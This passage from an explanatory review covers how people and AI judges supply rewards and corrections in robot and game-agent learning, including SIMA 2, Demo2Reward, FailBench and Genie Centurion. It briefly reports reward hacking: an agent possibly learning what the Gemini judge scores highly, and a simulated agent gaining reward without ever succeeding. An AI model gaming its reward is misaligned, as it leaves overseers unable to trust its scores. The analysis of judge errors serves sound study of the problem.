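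The team then put the agent in ASKA, a Viking survival game that was not in its training data, and used Gemini models for two of the jobs people had done. One model proposed a task the agent could probably manage in its current situation. Another scored a video of the attempt from 0 to 100, using a written rubric that covered whether the agent finished the task and avoided unnecessary actions. The team had adjusted the rubric until its scores agreed with people's choices on a small set of paired recordings. A score of 50 or more counted as success. The agent trained on its scored attempts, tried again, and repeated the cycle. The task-setting model could use the scores to assign more practice on weak skills.

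The team first ran the cycle on a fixed list of tasks, including gathering berries and putting out a campfire, so that any improvement would not come from easier tasks. The agent earned passing scores on less than a quarter of the tasks at the start and on all of them by the end. Its average score exceeded that of people with several hours' experience of the game. However, the Gemini judge that gave these scores also supplied the rewards, so some of the gain could reflect the agent learning what the judge scores highly rather than playing better.

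The test of the full cycle is more convincing. After practising tasks that Gemini chose, the agent followed instructions from people through the early stages of the game and built a shelter within an hour, getting much further than the original agent. The agent also practised in city scenes generated by Genie 3, a model that produces explorable 3D worlds. Scores on the practice tasks often rose by 25 points or more, and scores on most tasks in unfamiliar natural scenes rose too, again according to the Gemini judge.

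People supplied large amounts of behaviour data, suggested tasks, and set the judge's standard before the last stage, which was automated. They also directed the task-setting model towards particular kinds of skill. The automated stage is easier in a game, which can be reset without human effort, than on a robot, where someone has to clear up broken objects.

### Adapting a judge from three demonstrations

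A team without DeepMind's store of human ratings needs a way to set the judge's standard with less human data. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) presents Demo2Reward, which adapts an AI judge using three to ten demonstrations. The judge is an existing vision-language model, and the method changes only the instruction it receives.

The program first cuts each demonstration into clips that all start at the beginning and end at successive moments. In the mug task, nearly all of these clips would end before the mug was in the box and should count as failures. Human labels mark the point where success begins. The judge scores the clips, and a second model looks at a demonstration and some of the judge's mistakes and rewrites the instruction. The program keeps the new wording if it increases

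$$\text{TNR} + 0.01 \times \text{TPR},$$

where TNR is the share of unfinished clips that the judge correctly rejects and TPR is the share of finished clips it correctly accepts. It tries 100 rewrites, then starts again several times and keeps the best result.

For a simulated arm moving a can, the original judge accepted every finished clip but also 26.1% of the unfinished ones. After the rewriting, it accepted 68.8% of the finished clips and none of the unfinished ones. Missed successes only slow learning, whereas false ones teach the wrong behaviour. In another simulated task, an agent trained with an unadjusted judge collected more and more reward without ever succeeding.

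The formula gives a score of exactly 1 to a judge that rejects everything and only 1.007 to the improved judge for the can, which is why the program needs restarts. The 68.8% and the zero also come from the same demonstrations used to choose the wording. Those demonstrations all succeed, so they provide examples of unfinished attempts but not of a can dropped on the floor.

Policy training gives better evidence. When a real robot arm was trained to put a lid on a pot, Demo2Reward worked about as well as a hand-written success check. After around 100 episodes, the arm's success rate was 20 percentage points higher than with the unadjusted judge. For another task, Demo2Reward produced an instruction that described a blue stick as red, which apparently matched how the model interpreted the images. People may therefore find it hard to check such an instruction by reading it.

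### How often AI judges are wrong

*FailBench* tested 13 AI judges on 2,197 attempts from 14 collections. It scored them on balanced accuracy, the mean of a judge's accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures, so guessing scores 0.50. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 0.77. Judges did well when they could see which object had moved, but none scored above 0.60 when success depended on contact, as in assembling small parts. They tended to pass doubtful cases. Cropping the video to the area that mattered raised the best judge's average by 2.3 percentage points. Judges trained to detect robot failures mostly did worse than general models.

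Newer judges can do much better on a familiar robot. On one type of low-cost arm, *RoboJev* reached 95.2%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 93.3% with fewer images. On laboratories and robots that were not in its robot-specific training, RoboJev fell to 78.2%, slightly below the model it was built from. RoboJev is attractive because it is fast, judging an episode in about a quarter of a second. It could judge nearly 14,000 episodes in the hour a person needs for 20, not counting the time to prepare the videos.

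An error rate of this size does the most harm early in training. Suppose a judge is right about 77% of successes and 77% of failures. If the robot succeeds in five attempts out of 100, the judge will pass about four of the successes and 22 of the 95 failures, so 85% of the rewards go to failures. Once the robot succeeds in 90 attempts out of 100, only about 3% of the rewards go to failures. This favours using human judges at the start and AI judges later, as SIMA 2 did.

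A stricter threshold also helps. *VLAW* (2026) found that its judge model labeled too many failed attempts as successes when asked for a yes or no. Counting an attempt as successful only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8 sharply reduced these errors. This works best where the model's probabilities are reliable, and RoboJev's were much less reliable on unfamiliar robots.

Lee and colleagues showed the harm these errors do by repeating the monkey experiment, and a second one with a drawer, using two AI judges instead of the person.

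| Source of reward | Monkey onto towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before practice) | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| Lee and colleagues' reward model | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

Each figure comes from only 20 attempts, but the gap between the person and the weaker judge is too large for chance to explain. More accurate reward models also led to better policies in simulation, with a correlation of 0.83. Human judgement isn't a perfect reference either. When one person labelled 200 community videos for *RoboJev*, 65 were too ambiguous to judge.

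### One operator, two robots

*Genie Centurion* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, built at the robotics company AgiBot, that is meant to reduce the time operators spend watching between corrections. The system divides a task into steps such as grasping or placing. A model called Task Sentinel predicts from the current camera image whether the step is complete. If it is, the robot moves on. If the step is still incomplete after a set time, the robot stops and calls the operator, who can rewind it by up to three seconds and show it what to do.

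The Sentinel detects completion rather than failure because failures come in too many forms, and these change as the policy improves. To train it, annotators mark where each step begins and ends, and the last second of a successful step counts as complete.

The team first tested the corrections on four tasks: making a sandwich, inserting a connector, heating food in a microwave and typing. Scores gave partial credit, with 1 for full success. The average final score was 0.93 with corrections, compared with 0.38 with ordinary demonstrations and 0.53 with demonstrations during which people deliberately disturbed the scene. On average, the method needed 44.5% as many frames as ordinary demonstrations to reach the same performance. The number of frames doesn't measure hours of work, though, and early in training an operator watched a single robot continuously.

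The best use of the operator also changed as the policy improved. When the starting policy succeeded 20% of the time, scores on the sandwich task reached 0.69 if people corrected the robot where it had gone wrong and 0.50 if they rewound it first. When the starting policy succeeded 80% of the time, rewinding first was better, scoring 0.91 rather than 0.84. A weak policy apparently needs to learn how to recover from mistakes, and clean first attempts become more useful once the policy is good.

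In the labour-saving test, one operator looked after two sandwich-making robots. Efficiency was twice the share of recorded frames in which the robots weren't waiting for her, so the maximum was 2.

| Policy's success rate | Share of frames needing intervention | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 47% | 1.86 |
| 60% | 39% | 1.90 |
| 80% | 27% | 1.92 |

The efficiency measure counts a robot as productive whenever it isn't waiting, even if it is fumbling, so a score of 1.86 doesn't mean that one person did nearly the work of two. The intervention rates better indicate how many robots one person can supervise. Two robots that each need her help 47% of the time would take up 94% of her time, leaving too little for a third. At 27%, she could handle three robots at most, and only if no two needed her at the same time.

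The test covered one task, and the team scored policies on ten attempts per task. The main results include no error rate for the Sentinel, and the efficiency figure doesn't capture steps it wrongly marks as complete, because those cause no waiting. The team also didn't compare policies trained on data from the two-robot sessions with policies trained on data collected under full attention. The efficiency figure also leaves out the time people spent annotating the steps.

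### Laundry, a knife and ten balls

Folding laundry calls for a mix of human roles that changes over time. People fold well, so demonstrations are a good start, but cloth crumples in so many ways that more demonstrations of tidy folding soon bring diminishing returns. The towel and shirt-hanging results suggest that corrections help more at that point. An AI judge could later take over much of the scoring, because a bad fold does no harm, the robot can shake the shirt out and try again, and the camera can see the result clearly. The household still has to show or say how it likes its shirts folded.

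Handing someone a knife is a much worse candidate for automatic reward. Success depends on whether the other person has a firm grip before the robot lets go, and the judges in *FailBench* were close to chance on this sort of contact. A judge that passes doubtful cases would reward the robot for letting go too early. Behaviour at scale also leaves a gap, because people who hand over knives safely produce no recordings of a hand-over going wrong. The sensible plan is to start with a blunt dummy, have people deliberately create and correct awkward situations, and ask the receiver to judge each attempt. With a real blade, an operator may take over too late, so the robot also needs limits on its speed and force that training can't change.

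Now suppose the task is to keep ten balls in the air with two robot arms. Almost nobody can demonstrate this, and an operator who took over would drop the balls, so copying people helps little beyond the first few throws. Setting a goal and checking the result works well, because anyone can see a ball hit the floor, and a simple sensor can count the drops more reliably than an AI judge. SIMA 2 offers little evidence about such tasks because, before the main reinforcement learning stage, its team removed tasks that people couldn't finish in time. Demo2Reward would be hard to use too, because it needs recordings of success to adjust its judge.

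Rewards are harder to assign when nobody can judge the result of a task by looking, as with a weld that has to last 20 years. Human raters would be guessing, and an AI judge calibrated to their ratings would reproduce their guesses. The reward then has to come from a measurement, such as pulling sample welds apart, and people help most by choosing the right test.
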